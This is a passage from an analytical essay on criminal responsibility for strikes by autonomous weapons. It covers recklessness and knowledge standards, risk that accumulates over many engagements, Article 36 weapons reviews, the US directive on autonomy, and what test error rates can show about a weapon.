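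In other respects the prosecutor would have to prove more. Unlike the ICC crime, the grave breach requires that the attack caused death or serious injury. SIPRI expects causation to be hard to prove because outsiders may be unable to see how an autonomous weapon reached its decision. That worry seems exaggerated for a munition that visibly hits a bus, since investigators can show that it killed the passengers even if they never learn why it targeted the bus.

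"Wilfully" also adds little to a charge of disproportionate attack, because the Protocol makes such an attack a grave breach only if the attacker launches it "in the knowledge" that it will cause excessive harm. Recklessness about the harm is not enough there either.

Because the ICTY closed in 2017 and the ICC applies its own Statute, the Protocol's standard now matters mainly in national courts. SIPRI notes that States choose which definitions of war crimes to write into their laws. The same commander, with the same report, might therefore be guilty in one country but not in another.

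### Could the ICC convict for recklessness?

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo argues that the ICC should move closer to *Galić* by interpreting the crime of attacking civilians to include dolus eventualis and recklessness. The crime would then cover a person who uses artificial intelligence in an attack, knows it might hit civilians, and accepts that risk. She says this interpretation would better capture what is criminal about the conduct.

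Gaeta quotes Bo's description of the meaning of "intentionally" as "an either/or situation". If the word covers at least the most serious kinds of risk-taking, the ICC can punish most types of indiscriminate attack; otherwise, it cannot punish most of them. Gaeta agrees but thinks the ICC's texts have already settled the question. The Elements of Crimes require intent both to attack and to make civilians the object of the attack. In her view, the Court can punish an indiscriminate attack without an intent to attack civilians only if the attack is disproportionate and takes place in a war between States.

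Bo has some support in the case law. The Katanga judges accepted that indiscriminate attacks "may qualify as intentional attacks" on civilians, especially where the damage is so great that the attacker appears to have meant it. But they added that an indiscriminate attack is not automatically an attack on civilians, because the attacker's state of mind is decisive. They therefore treated indiscriminate fire as evidence of intent, not as a substitute for it. How far a court could infer intent in the same way from a weapon's known inaccuracy is a separate question of evidence.

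Article 22 of the Statute is another difficulty for Bo, because it requires judges to construe crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Van der Wilt thinks criminal law should work this way because its penalties are so grave. He accepts oblique intent for attacks on civilians, but thinks recklessness is not enough for a disproportionate attack. Bo's proposal therefore seems more persuasive as an argument for changing the Statute than as a reading of the current text.

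She thinks even the lower standard would not be met in most cases where people and machines select targets together, because automation changes what the people involved notice and understand. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022), she gives the example of a weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but targets a bus, and an operator who does not suspend the attack. The operator might fail to perceive the risk to civilians, or might foresee it and go ahead. A rule on recklessness could convict the operator only if they foresaw the risk. The commander in the invented case might have foreseen it, but only if the 15% figure had reached them.

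### Deliberate ignorance

If guilt depends on knowledge, some people will avoid learning the facts. A commander might tell a staff officer to leave the figures for towns out of the briefing. Some legal systems treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as knowledge. American federal courts, for instance, can do so if the accused believed that a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

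Article 30 of the ICC Statute defines knowledge as awareness and does not expressly cover people who avoid becoming aware. ICTY trial judges came closer to covering them in *Blaškić* and *Kordić*, two cases about attacks on Bosnian Muslim villages. They required the attacker to have acted "in the knowledge, or when it was impossible not to know" that the targets were civilian. Van der Wilt recounts that the appeal judges in *Blaškić* rejected the suggestion that military necessity could justify such an attack but did not change that wording.

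"Impossible not to know" can mean two things. It may be a way of proving awareness, since judges can disbelieve a commander who claims not to have known something nobody could miss. The ICC can also reason this way, because the Elements of Crimes allow judges to infer knowledge from the circumstances. Alternatively, the phrase may extend guilt to people who did not know but ought to have, which is much harder to reconcile with Article 30.

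Even a broad rule on deliberate ignorance would be of limited use against the commander in the bus case. At most, a court could treat the commander as knowing the 15% error rate reported in the missing pages. The ICC requires near certainty, so knowing that figure would not be enough for a conviction, and neither would refusing to read it. Such a rule could matter a great deal under the *Galić* standard, where knowledge of a substantial risk may be enough.

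Ignorance of what is being targeted is more dangerous for the accused than ignorance of the weapon's test results. Suppose a drone is sending live video of the town, an officer says it shows only buses, and the commander orders the screen off before launching. The commander has avoided learning what the targets are. A court that treated the commander as knowing this could find an intent to attack civilians without any test report.

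### The arithmetic of many engagements

So far, the commander has launched one munition. Commanders who use a weapon regularly face a different forecast, because small risks add up.

If the chance of a wrong strike in one engagement is *p*, the chance of a correct one is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* engagements are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can only estimate *p* from a limited number of trials, but the figures below treat the two test results as exact.

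| Error rate | Engagements | Chance of at least one wrong strike | Average number of wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (open country) | 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 2% | 50 | 64% | 1 |
| 2% | 200 | 98% | 4 |
| 15% (towns) | 1 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 15% | 20 | 96% | 3 |

A commander who plans 20 engagements in towns can be almost as sure that at least one strike will hit the wrong target as a commander who plans 200 in open country.

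The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong strike makes the next no more or less likely. This is doubtful for software. Gaeta cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre's warning that a flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical system. All munitions of a given model may make the same mistake under the same conditions.

Suppose that in one town in four the local buses look very like armoured vehicles to the munition's sensors. The munition errs in 45% of engagements there and in 5% elsewhere, so the average is still 15%. For 20 engagements in a single town, chosen without knowing which kind it is, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 73%. It would be 96% if every town had the same 15% error rate, and it is lower here because the errors are concentrated in a few towns. But if the first engagement goes wrong, the chance that this is one of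 the bad towns rises from 25% to 75%, and the chance that the next engagement will also go wrong rises from 15% to 35%.

Assuming independence therefore overstates how sure a commander can be before the campaign, and understates what the commander should learn from the first mistake.

Not every wrong strike hits civilians. If only one in three misidentified objects is a vehicle with civilians in it, the risk of hitting civilians in towns falls to 5% per engagement. The chance of at least one such strike is then 64% over 20 engagements and reaches 95% after 59.

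### Near certainty over a campaign

The commander may be nearly certain that some strike in the campaign will hit civilians, while thinking that each particular strike probably will not. No court has decided in a case about autonomous weapons whether that state of mind satisfies a rule about a particular attack.

A prosecutor could compare the commander to a shopkeeper who knows that one tin in a batch of 200 contains poison and sells them all. Each customer runs a risk of only 0.5%, but the shopkeeper knows that somebody will be poisoned. Not knowing which customer it will be is no defence, and the ICC Statute likewise does not require an attacker to know the victims' identities.

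The prosecutor could also argue that an attack may be larger than a single strike. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence", in the plural, and the Katanga judges considered an assault on a whole village. They found that fighters who shot indiscriminately at soldiers and civilians fleeing together knew that civilians' deaths "would occur in the ordinary course of events", without asking whether each fighter knew that a particular bullet would hit a civilian. If judges had to examine every munition separately, a commander could avoid being certain that any one launch would kill civilians by dividing the operation into enough launches.

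The defence would reply that criminal law joins a state of mind to a particular act. On the day the munition hit the bus, the commander made one launch and knew of a 15% risk, which launches on other days did not increase. If the risks were added up, a commander who used the weapon 200 times in open country, as the reviewers intended, would reach a 98% chance of at least one mistake, while one who used it once in a town, against their conditions, would reach only 15%, so the careful commander would be closer to guilt than the careless one. Any army would also become nearly certain to make a mistake eventually, since a weapon with an error rate of 0.1% has about a 95% chance of at least one in 3,000 engagements. Governments that build long tunnels may be nearly certain that a worker will die, but nobody says that they intend the death.

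The shopkeeper comparison is the weaker of the two in most campaigns. The shopkeeper knows that the poisoned tin is already in the batch and that whoever buys it will be poisoned, whereas the commander makes a series of separate decisions and can stop after any of them. The comparison does fit if the commander commits everything at once, for example by releasing 20 munitions over a town with no means of recalling them, because that single decision makes unlawful harm nearly certain. If the launches are spread over months, the defence has the better argument.

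Even a court that accepted the larger attack would have to fit it to a crime, and each of the available crimes raises its own problem:

- **Attacking civilians.** On the Katanga judges' view, the commander must mean to make civilians the object of the attack, so certainty about the outcome does not help. On van der Wilt's view it might, but the commander could answer that the object of the operation as a whole was armour, and that the wrong strikes were side effects.
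- **Disproportionate attack.** Treating the 20 launches as one attack makes it nearly certain that something will go wrong. It also allows the commander to count all the advantage. The court would have to weigh about three wrong strikes against about 17 correct ones, and decide whether the commander knew that the harm would be clearly excessive.
- **Wilful killing or murder.** Here death is a consequence, so awareness that it will occur is enough, and a prosecutor can make the best use of the arithmetic. McDougall has this charge in mind for the deployer who knowingly sends an unreliable weapon into a crowded area. In a war between States, however, wilful killing requires victims whom the Geneva Conventions protect. Van der Wilt notes that the Fourth Convention covers people in the hands of the opposing side and does not deal with civilians hit from the air. The bus passengers might therefore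 fall outside it, whereas the crime of murder in a civil war raises no such difficulty.

Reports of earlier mistakes are more useful to a prosecutor than the sums, because they change what the commander knows about the next launch and so avoid the problem of aggregation. This is why McDougall's example of a commander who keeps using a weapon after learning that it strikes indiscriminately is persuasive. A single mistake would not be enough. The commander would need to know of a fault that made the next wrong strike practically inevitable, and even in the imagined bad towns the risk per engagement was 45%.

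If the munition is already in the air, the commander's only relevant conduct may be failing to recall it. SIPRI points out that the ICC Statute's negotiators could not agree on a general rule on liability for omissions, so it is disputed whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing the crime. Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) examines how criminal law could treat such a failure as equivalent to carrying out the attack. A commander who watched the first of 20 munitions hit a bus and left the other 19 circling would be hard to acquit, but the prosecutor would first have to persuade the judges that doing nothing can amount to directing an attack.

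## How a weapons review works and what records it leaves

The munition's error rates and the limits on where commanders may use it come from a process that started long before the launch. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies whenever a State studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The State must determine whether the Protocol or any other international law that binds it would prohibit the use of that weapon, means or method "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few IHL rules that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

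Article 36 is a single sentence. It does not specify how a State should carry out a review, as the ICRC notes, and it creates no outside body to check the result. The contents of a review record therefore depend largely on each State's own procedure.

### Which States have to review their weapons

The duty binds the States that have joined the Protocol, which the ICRC says are the vast majority. Some States that have not joined also review their weapons, though lawyers disagree about whether they have to.

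All States arguably must review new weapons, according to the ICRC's standard handbook, *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006). Lawand reasons that every State is forbidden to use unlawful weapons, so a State acting in good faith must find out whether a new weapon is unlawful. *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020) also holds that all States must carry out reviews.

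A rule of customary law needs widespread practice by States that believe the law requires it. According to the ICRC, only a few countries are known to have formal review procedures. A State outside the Protocol, such as the United States, can also explain its reviews as its own policy rather than a legal obligation. Lawand's argument gives every careful government a good reason to review its weapons, but a sensible way to obey one rule does not automatically become a separate rule. The case that all States have a legal duty to review weapons therefore looks weaker than the case that they should do so as good practice.

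Whether a State has a legal duty to review weapons matters to the bus passengers' families only if it never reviewed the munition. In that case, a State with the duty has broken the law before anyone launches the munition. If the State has no such duty, the missing review is at most evidence that its forces did not take feasible precautions.

### From the first request to the signed decision

A review begins when somebody tells the lawyers about the weapon. Lawand recommends doing this as early as possible, while the weapon is still an idea, and reviewing it again during development and before purchase. Changing a design is much easier than cancelling a contract. A State that buys a finished weapon abroad must also do its own review rather than simply adopt the seller's conclusions. The first document is usually a *request for review*, which describes what the armed forces want the weapon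 for. If the request listed only tanks in open country as a munition's targets, the State could hardly claim later that it had always intended the munition for towns.

It may be unclear what the review request for an autonomous weapon should cover. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, from the sensor that finds a target to the weapon that strikes it, as a weapon system in its own right. If a State reviews only the munition, there may be no review record for the software that determines where it searches.

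Next, the reviewers collect information. Lawand lists a technical description of the weapon, its intended use, its accuracy and reliability, the area it affects, the injuries it causes and its effects on the environment. For an AWS, reviewers also need to know the target profiles, the data engineers used to train the software and the conditions in which it failed. Lawand advises States to let reviewers demand further information and order extra tests. This stage produces the *technical file*, the *concept of employment* (a description of how forces expect to use the weapon), the *test plan* and the *test reports*. The 2% and 15% figures would appear in a test report, and how much they can establish is a statistical question. The test plan, which is easier to overlook, shows which conditions the testers decided not to try.

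In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Boulanin says that such assessments need significant technical and financial resources and recommends that States share information to reduce the cost.

The lawyers then work through a series of questions:

1. Does a treaty or customary rule ban this type of weapon? A 1995 protocol, for example, bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.
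2. Would the weapon cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning harm to combatants that serves no military purpose?
3. Is it indiscriminate by nature, in the sense of the rule of distinction?
4. Would it cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment?
5. If no existing rule deals with the weapon, is it compatible with the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience?

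Their answers go into a *legal opinion*. The munition would probably pass all five tests, because it carries an ordinary warhead and can be aimed well enough in open country.

Someone must then decide whether to approve the weapon, approve it within limits, send it back for changes or refuse it. The reviewers' conclusion may be binding in some review systems and only advice that a minister can override in others. The result is a *signed decision*, which should identify who took responsibility and when. If a minister overrode the lawyers, an investigator would need both their opinion and the decision to see the disagreement.

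The *conditions of use* follow from the words "in some or all circumstances", since a weapon may be lawful in one setting and not in another. Sanders and Copeland see restricting use as one of the main functions of a review. A review can stop a State from using an inherently unlawful AWS and restrict other systems where they cannot comply with IHL predictably and reliably. Besides limiting the munition to open country, the reviewers might cap its flight time and require someone to watch the area.

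The reason for each condition matters as much as the condition. The reviewers might rule out use in towns because the munition made too many mistakes there, because nobody had tested it there, or because the radio link fails between tall buildings. A commander who ignores the condition takes a different risk in each case. If the opinion gives the condition without the reason, it is much weaker evidence of what a commander who read it understood.

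Finally, a State has to repeat the review if it modifies the weapon. Lawand adds that it should also reexamine weapons already in service when it joins a treaty that affects them. A repeat review should leave either a new opinion or a note explaining why the old one still applies. The note can be short, but it may be the only proof that anyone considered whether a change mattered. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, wants States to do more, including ongoing reviews and an automatic new review when evidence of harm emerges. Under such a rule, the first strike on a bus would lead to a dated document, and anyone who received it could no longer claim that the next strike was unexpected.

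Lawand recommends that States keep permanent records of every review, including reviews of weapons they rejected. If a State later bought a new version of a weapon its lawyers had rejected, the earlier opinion would contain their reasons.

### Why reviewers traditionally stop at the weapon itself

Reviewers traditionally ask whether a weapon is unlawful by nature, and leave distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack to the commander who uses it. The five questions do not cover whether a particular attack would be lawful.

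A State reviewing a weapon has to consider its normal, expected use, because reviewers working in peacetime do not know who will be near the target or how valuable the target will be. Whether a rifle kills a soldier or a child depends on the person holding it, not on its design. The drafters of Article 36 also accepted that States need not examine every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

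The test for an indiscriminate weapon is hard to fail. The usual example of a weapon that fails it is the German V-2 rocket of the Second World War, which could barely hit a particular city. A munition that finds the right target in 98% of engagements in open country does not come close to failing the test.

Under the narrow approach, reviewers ask only whether the munition has a normal lawful use. In the invented bus case, its performance in open country would answer that question, so a correct legal opinion could omit the 15% error rate in towns and contain nothing to warn the commander. The reviewers in that case did set conditions, but only because they asked a broader question.

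Article 36 does not limit reviewers to asking whether a weapon would be unlawful in all circumstances. Its phrase "in some or all circumstances" suggests that partial illegality matters too, and Lawand says that reviewers cannot separate a weapon from the way its users expect to employ it. She accepts that commanders must apply rules such as proportionality case by case, but thinks reviewers can still consider whether the weapon's foreseeable effects would allow lawful use in the expected situations.

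### Testing an autonomous weapon against the rules on attacks

Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2022), in *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems*, argue that reviewers must also test an AWS against the rules on attacks. The traditional division between weapons law and the rules on attacks assumes that a person identifies the target. When a munition identifies the target instead, its software does part of the work that the rules on attacks govern. Reviewers can examine that software in advance, including how often it mistakes buses for tanks.

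The invented munition makes it easier to see what the wider review would add:

| Rule | What the reviewers would have to find out | A condition that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | How often the munition mistakes other objects for armoured vehicles, and in what terrain | Use only in open country |
| Proportionality | Whether it can detect people near the target | A small search area and short flight time, so that the commander can estimate the harm before launch |
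| Precautions | Whether anyone can see what it has selected and call off the attack | Launch only with a working radio link and a camera over the area |

The wider review can ask whether a commander who uses the munition in a certain way could still comply with the rules. If the munition cannot notice a farmer beside a tank, for example, the commander has to rule out farmers before launching it. Because the question is about the commander, the review avoids the objection that it makes no sense to ask whether a machine complies with rules that bind human beings.

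Proportionality raises a more serious objection. Whether harm is excessive depends on the military advantage of a particular attack, which laboratory tests cannot measure in advance. Reviewers can examine what the munition detects and how large its blast is, but they cannot approve the judgement about whether the harm is excessive. Copeland et al.'s argument is therefore strongest for distinction, where testers can count mistakes.

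Commanders may also mistakenly treat approval as permission for any attack that meets its conditions. Approval lists the settings in which lawful use is possible, and the commander must still decide whether to launch each attack. Suppose reviewers approved a munition only for open country, and a column of refugees is crossing the area. The reviewers could not have known this, and the commander has to cancel the launch.

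Governments have yet to agree on how to conduct the wider review. Sanders and Copeland complained in 2020 that there were no standard methods or protocols. In April 2024, the Australian Defence Force invited experts from eight States to Sydney for the second meeting on legal review of autonomous weapons in just over a year. Copeland chaired the meeting, and *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) summarises it.

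### Weapons that change after the review

A review describes the weapon as tested, so its record stays accurate as long as the software does not change. If engineers release an update, the State can test it and, if necessary, review the weapon again.

An enemy can adapt faster than weapons software is normally updated. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that sensors no longer recognise them. The friendly side updates its software, and the enemy tries something else. The software may then need to change again within hours, but a normal update would take weeks or months. Participants asked at what point such a change needs a new legal review.

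The important question about a change to a weapon is whether it could alter what the weapon attacks or how well its user can control it. The name of the change is a poor guide to this. For example, an update that teaches a munition to recognise tanks covered in tyres sounds minor, because the intended targets are still tanks. But the easiest way to make the munition find more disguised tanks may be to loosen its criteria for identifying a tank, and it may then mistake more buses for tanks. An update that only saves battery power is unlikely to have this effect.

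Some future weapons may keep learning in the field, like Matthias's Mars rover. The 15% error rate would then apply only to the munition as it left the factory. After a month over a town, the true rate might be 5% or 40%, and two munitions from the same batch might have different rates because they had learned from data on different streets.

The most widely supported solution is to keep reviewing these weapons after deployment. Lawyers or technicians would check them at intervals, or after a certain amount of learning, and withdraw any whose behaviour had changed too much. These checks are a sensible additional safeguard, but they can't legally replace the first review, because Article 36 requires the State to determine a weapon's legality when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. A field review can find that a weapon has become unlawful, but the State will have been using it since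 the change.

How much a State can leave to field reviews should depend on what the weapon can learn and how badly that could go wrong. If a munition may learn only which altitude saves fuel, its learning hardly affects the legal questions, and an occasional check is enough. If it may redefine what counts as an armoured vehicle, reviewers cannot tell in advance whether next month's version will be lawful, so the State would have to put firm limits on the learning before deployment or switch the learning off. In cases between these two, reviewers could approve a tested range of behaviour and require the weapon to stop if it leaves that range.

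Field reviews also face practical obstacles. A unit at the front has few captured vehicles to test against, little time, and possibly no lawyer who understands the software. It may also badly want the weapon to pass review.

No matter who changes the software, investigators need a *version history*, a dated record of each change, the tests that followed it and the units that received it. The mission log must also identify the version on board. Otherwise the prosecutor may have an accurate test report for software that was not in the munition that hit the bus.

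### The American directive on autonomy in weapons

The United States has a published procedure specifically for autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Known as Directive 3000.09, it replaced a 2012 version and adds a decision by senior officials to the ordinary tests and legal review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, although news reports often suggest that it does.

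The directive exempts autonomous weapons from the senior decision if an operator supervises them and they attack objects, not people, to protect bases, ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles under an operator's supervision can qualify. The Pentagon's acquisition rules must require officials to document that an exemption applies, both before development and before fielding (putting the weapon into operational use).

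The invented munition would not be exempt, because a commander who tells it to find armoured vehicles has named only a general class of targets. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator has selected its individual targets or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks. Neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank counts as a specific group.

Three officials must therefore approve the munition before formal development: the Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they must verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. If the weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, it must end the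 engagement or ask an operator for input.

A second decision comes before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the research official. By now the three must verify that:

- testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- commanders and operators have training and instructions that explain its limitations;
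- somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures; and
- the full legal review is complete.

This comes close to the wider review that Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders want. The officials must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in itself and that people can use it in accordance with the law of war. An approval signed on that basis would give an investigator more information than a traditional legal opinion, and it would name three very senior officials.

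A review record would not necessarily contain a numerical error limit. The directive asks officials to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, but it sets no maximum error rate. It tells the research official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" human judgement a flexible term, with no fixed level that suits every context.

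Under the directive's more precise rule, a modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Units must also use weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing and approval. If officials had approved the munition only for open country, an American commander who sent it into a town would therefore violate Pentagon policy, whether or not the strike broke IHL.

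The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review and its checklist in cases of urgent military need. The directive separately instructs the armed services to carry out legal reviews, so by its wording, a weapon whose senior review was waived should still have a legal opinion, but the two senior approvals may be missing.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The Pentagon must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a law for the 2026 financial year requires it to notify Congress of any waiver. Copies of these documents will therefore exist outside the Pentagon, though the public may not be able to read them.

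### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The January 2023 directive was still the latest version when the Congressional Research Service updated its account in March 2026. On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. According to CSIS, this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* urged officials to use it to tighten the definitions.

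The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI, but it also requires testing and reliable, controllable systems. It gave officials 120 days to submit standardised methods for testing AI used in national security. If the Pentagon revises the directive every year, investigators will have to find out which edition applied when officials approved the weapon and which applied when the commander used it.

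Legal reviews of counter-drone weapons have already become faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 under which lawyers should finish these reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported. Hegseth later reissued the memo as a "corrected copy", according to Vincent (2026). The memo also requires officials to reuse test results and approvals from other parts of the military, and every refusal to let a unit use such a weapon needs a signed explanation.

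Ten days may be enough to read a complete file, but it is hardly enough to order new trials if the file is missing information. Reusing test results saves time and loses little if the second unit faces the same conditions, but tests over a desert base reveal little about debris falling on a city. Some of these weapons will also fall under the directive's exemption for defending bases and ships, and the quick legal review may then be the main legal document about them.

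Monitoring after fielding is also uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials in charge of ten military AI projects, including weapons and other tools. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey is far too small to represent the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. If nobody monitors a fielded weapon, people may not notice when it starts to encounter conditions that its reviewers never considered.

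## What test results can and cannot show about a weapon's behaviour

The invented munition's error rates of 2% in open country and 15% in towns are only estimates. Suppose they come from 300 test engagements in open country, where the munition picked the wrong object 6 times, and 60 in towns, where it did so 9 times. How much those counts can prove about the strike on the bus depends on how the testers ran the trials and how closely the range resembled the town.

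### What testers count

Testers can count several kinds of failure. Each needs its own denominator, meaning the number of occasions on which that failure could have happened.

| Failure | Example | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attack | The munition attacks a bus as an armoured vehicle | All the attacks it makes |
| False alarm | The software classifies a passing bus as an armoured vehicle | All the civilian vehicles its sensors pass over |
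| Missed target | The munition flies past a tank | All the armoured vehicles its sensors pass over |
| Failed abort | The munition keeps diving after an order to break off | All the occasions on which it should have broken off |

The 2% and 15% are rates of wrong attacks. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of American military AI, uses the term *precision* for the share of identified targets that really are targets. The munition's precision was therefore 98% in open country and 85% in towns. *Recall* is the share of real targets that the software finds, and *accuracy* is the share of all its classifications that are correct.

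Software can be highly accurate even when a large share of the attacks it causes are wrong. Suppose it recognises 90% of armoured vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for one. In open country, a batch of munitions passes over 100 armoured vehicles and 400 civilian ones. The munitions attack 90 armoured vehicles and 2 civilian ones, so about 2% of the attacks are wrong. In a town with 10 armoured vehicles and 400 civilian ones, they attack 9 and 2, so about 18% of the attacks are wrong, although the software's error rates have not changed. Its accuracy in the town is still over 99%, because it correctly ignores 398 of the 400 civilian vehicles.

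The share of attacks that are wrong depends partly on the traffic. In a street with only buses, every attack will be wrong, whatever the average in the test report. If the testers also report the false-alarm rate, a commander who knows roughly what is on the road can estimate the share for that street.

Engineers can usually reduce missed targets by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Recognition software typically gives each object a score, and the munition attacks only if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the munition attacks more tanks but also more buses misidentified as tanks. Somebody had to decide how many buses the State would risk hitting for each extra tank hit, and an investigator may learn more from that decision than from the error rate.

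Testers often have little data on aborts. If they ordered 20 aborts and the munition obeyed every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

### What 60 trials can establish

If the testers repeated the 60 town trials, they would probably not get exactly 9 errors again. If the true error rate were 15%, most repeats would produce between 4 and 15 errors. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a *confidence interval*, the range of true rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. In the exact method, the lower end is the rate at which 9 or more errors would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 9 or fewer errors would occur 2.5% of the time.

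| Setting | Errors | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 6 in 300 | 2% | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| Towns | 9 in 60 | 15% | 7.1% to 26.6% |

The 95% describes the method. Testers who always calculate their intervals this way will capture the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The two intervals do not overlap, so the testers can be confident that the munition does worse in towns. They are much less sure how much worse. The estimated ratio is 7.5, but a standard approximation gives a range of about 3 to 20.

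A common shortcut for the interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the estimated rate and *n* the number of trials. For the towns it gives 6% to 24%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, uses a nearly identical formula to calculate in advance how many test cases are needed. Estimating the town rate to within two percentage points would take about 1,200 trials instead of 60. According to the paper, collecting that much test data usually takes a great deal of time.

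These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If the testers flew ten runs in each of six towns, past the same parked vehicles, they learned less than they would have from 60 different streets. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between runs in the same town, the 60 trials give about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 5% to 39%. A reader who sees only "9 in 60" cannot tell whether the runs were grouped this way.

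If the munition had made no mistakes in 300 trials, the shortcut formula would give an interval of zero width, as though the weapon were perfect. The better approach is to calculate how often an imperfect weapon would produce the same result. As with repeated engagements, a weapon with mistake rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ of making no mistakes. If *p* is 1%, this is about 5%, so a clean result would be rather surprising. If *p* is 0.5%, it is 22%, which is not surprising. The clean result therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%.

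As a rule of thumb, testers can estimate an upper limit on the error rate by dividing 3 by the number of clean trials, so they would need about 3,000 to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%. The munition must also have had the opportunity to make the error in those trials. If there were no buses on the range, testers cannot tell from 300 clean trials how the munition would respond to a bus.

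Testers can also mislead readers by merging results. Together, the two sets of trials produced 15 errors in 360, or 4.2%, but that rate applies only to the mix of terrain the testers chose. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends re-weighting results to match the expected conditions of use. If a commander plans to fly 80% of missions in towns and 20% in open country, the expected error rate is 12.4%. Re-weighting works only for conditions that somebody has tested, so it cannot account for snow if nobody flew the munition in snow.

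### Why the rate can change in combat

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in results under the test conditions, but not for the often larger risk that combat conditions will differ.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. They can fire an ordinary shell at a few distances and use physics to predict its behaviour at others. The guidebook notes that machine-learning components may have no comparable model for predicting behaviour in untested conditions, so good results in sunshine and in fog do not guarantee good results in light mist.

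A change of scene alone can sharply reduce the accuracy of recognition software. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, Shaya (2026) trained a neural network to recognise vehicles in radar images from *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle in five places. Shaya used only the two plainest scenes, sandstone and bare soil, for training, and repeated the training three times to check that the results were stable. The network named the right type of vehicle in 96.8% of the images from those scenes that it had not trained on. In images from a factory, a town and a wood, it was right 22.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

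The background was part of the explanation. When Shaya hid the vehicles, the network named 75.6% of them correctly in the familiar scenes from the surroundings alone, but only 6.9% in the new ones. When Shaya showed it only the vehicles, its score in the new scenes rose to 30.8%. The network had learned to associate vehicles with the ground they stood on, which misled it in new scenes. The problem also affects MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. The same kind of network scored 99.1% on the full images and 73.3% with the vehicles hidden.

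The fall from 96.8% to 22.8% probably exaggerates what would happen to a real weapon. The network trained on only two scenes and had to tell 40 types apart, so confusing two models of lorry counted as an error. A munition only has to distinguish armoured vehicles from everything else, and a serious weapons programme would train it on more varied images. But the experiment shows that software that has partly learned the wrong thing can still get an excellent test result, with a narrow interval, and that testers will notice the problem only if they test the software somewhere new.

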